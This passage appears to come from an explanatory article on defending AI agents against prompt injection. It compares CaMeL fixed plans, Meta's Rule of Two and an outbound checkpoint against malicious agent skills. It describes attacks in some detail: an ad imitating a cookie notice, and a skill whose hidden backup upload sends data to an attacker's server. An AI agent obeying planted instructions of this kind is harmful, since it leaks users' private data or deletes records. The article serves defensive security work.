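An attacker could still exploit the fixed plan with an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice. The agent, following its plan to dismiss such notices, would click on it and land on the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues tried two additional checks, and versions of the attack got past both. A policy is little help here because a click at a given point on the screen might close a window or buy a product, whereas an email has a recipient that the interpreter can check.

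### Meta's Rule of Two

CaMeL requires a special interpreter and a policy for each tool. Meta's Agents Rule of Two requires only that a developer limit an agent to two of three abilities in one session: reading untrusted input, reaching private data, and changing something or communicating externally. Lockdown Mode roughly follows this rule by keeping the first two abilities and removing much of the third.

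Meta shows how a developer could restrict each property. A travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's private details must ask before every booking or payment, and it cannot open web addresses it has constructed itself. A research assistant that sends requests across the web runs in a browser with no logged-in accounts. A coding agent that can change a company's live systems reads only material from approved authors.

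An agent that needs all three can work under supervision, start a new session whose context contains none of the earlier text, or make a one-way switch within a session. For example, it might first browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens the company's internal systems. Any planted text still in its context then cannot make it send private data out. For full protection, the agent should also lose the ability to change those systems, because the text could otherwise lead it to delete records.

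Human approval is the weakest of these options. Meta itself warns that users may approve actions without checking them, as most of Anthropic's testers did, and that approval does not suit agents that work in the background. Developers can also misjudge which abilities an agent has, because data may leave by a route other than a tool, as it did in EchoLeak.

### The objection from skills

Schmotz and colleagues, who built the Skill-Inject test, argue that systems like CaMeL depend on an assumption that does not hold for skills. CaMeL derives its plan from the user's request, but a user who asks for a presentation has not described the steps in the presentation skill. Somebody else wrote those steps, and the agent reads them only after the task has begun.

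CaMeL could treat the skill as untrusted data. The quarantined model could then read it but not add steps to the plan, which would make most skills useless. If the privileged model reads the skill instead, a malicious instruction can become part of the plan. The privileged model might include the backup upload from Skill-Inject's presentation skill, and the interpreter would run it like any other step. The check on the destination might also fail, because the privileged model would have copied the server's address into its own program, where the interpreter could treat it as trusted.

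This is a strong objection to fixed plans, and current products make it harder to answer. Pan and colleagues point out that the model usually decides whether to load a skill, with no separate program controlling the choice. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a single approval at installation gives a skill's instructions lasting authority, similar to that of the assistant's operator. A developer could have the planner read only reviewed skills, chosen before the task starts. The plan would then be only as trustworthy as the review, and the agent would have to verify that it had the reviewed version, which was the check missing in Plugin4Shell.

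Limits on outgoing data do not require a plan in advance, so the objection does not apply to them in the same way. In ChatGPT, Lockdown Mode would block the same outgoing routes for a malicious skill as for a malicious web page, but it does not cover Codex, where many people use skills. The Rule of Two still works if the developer counts a stranger's skill as untrusted input, but the agent must then give up either access to private data or the ability to act without supervision.

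*RuntimeTickets* (2026) offers a more specific reply, which assumes that an attacker may have written every word of the skill and can mislead any model that reads it. Before the task starts, the software running the agent records what the agent should deliver, how much and to whom, and which of the organisation's own servers any task may use. All outgoing connections pass through a checkpoint that the skill cannot alter. However the skill is worded, the checkpoint can allow the upload if the backup server belongs to the company and block it if the server belongs to a stranger.

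This fits the recommendation of Schmotz and colleagues to treat skills as untrusted, give them few rights and authorise actions according to their context. But a checkpoint on outgoing connections cannot stop a skill from deleting files on the user's computer. The software also has to know the proper recipient before the task begins. If the address comes from a document the agent reads during the task, as Bob's did, a person still has to confirm it.
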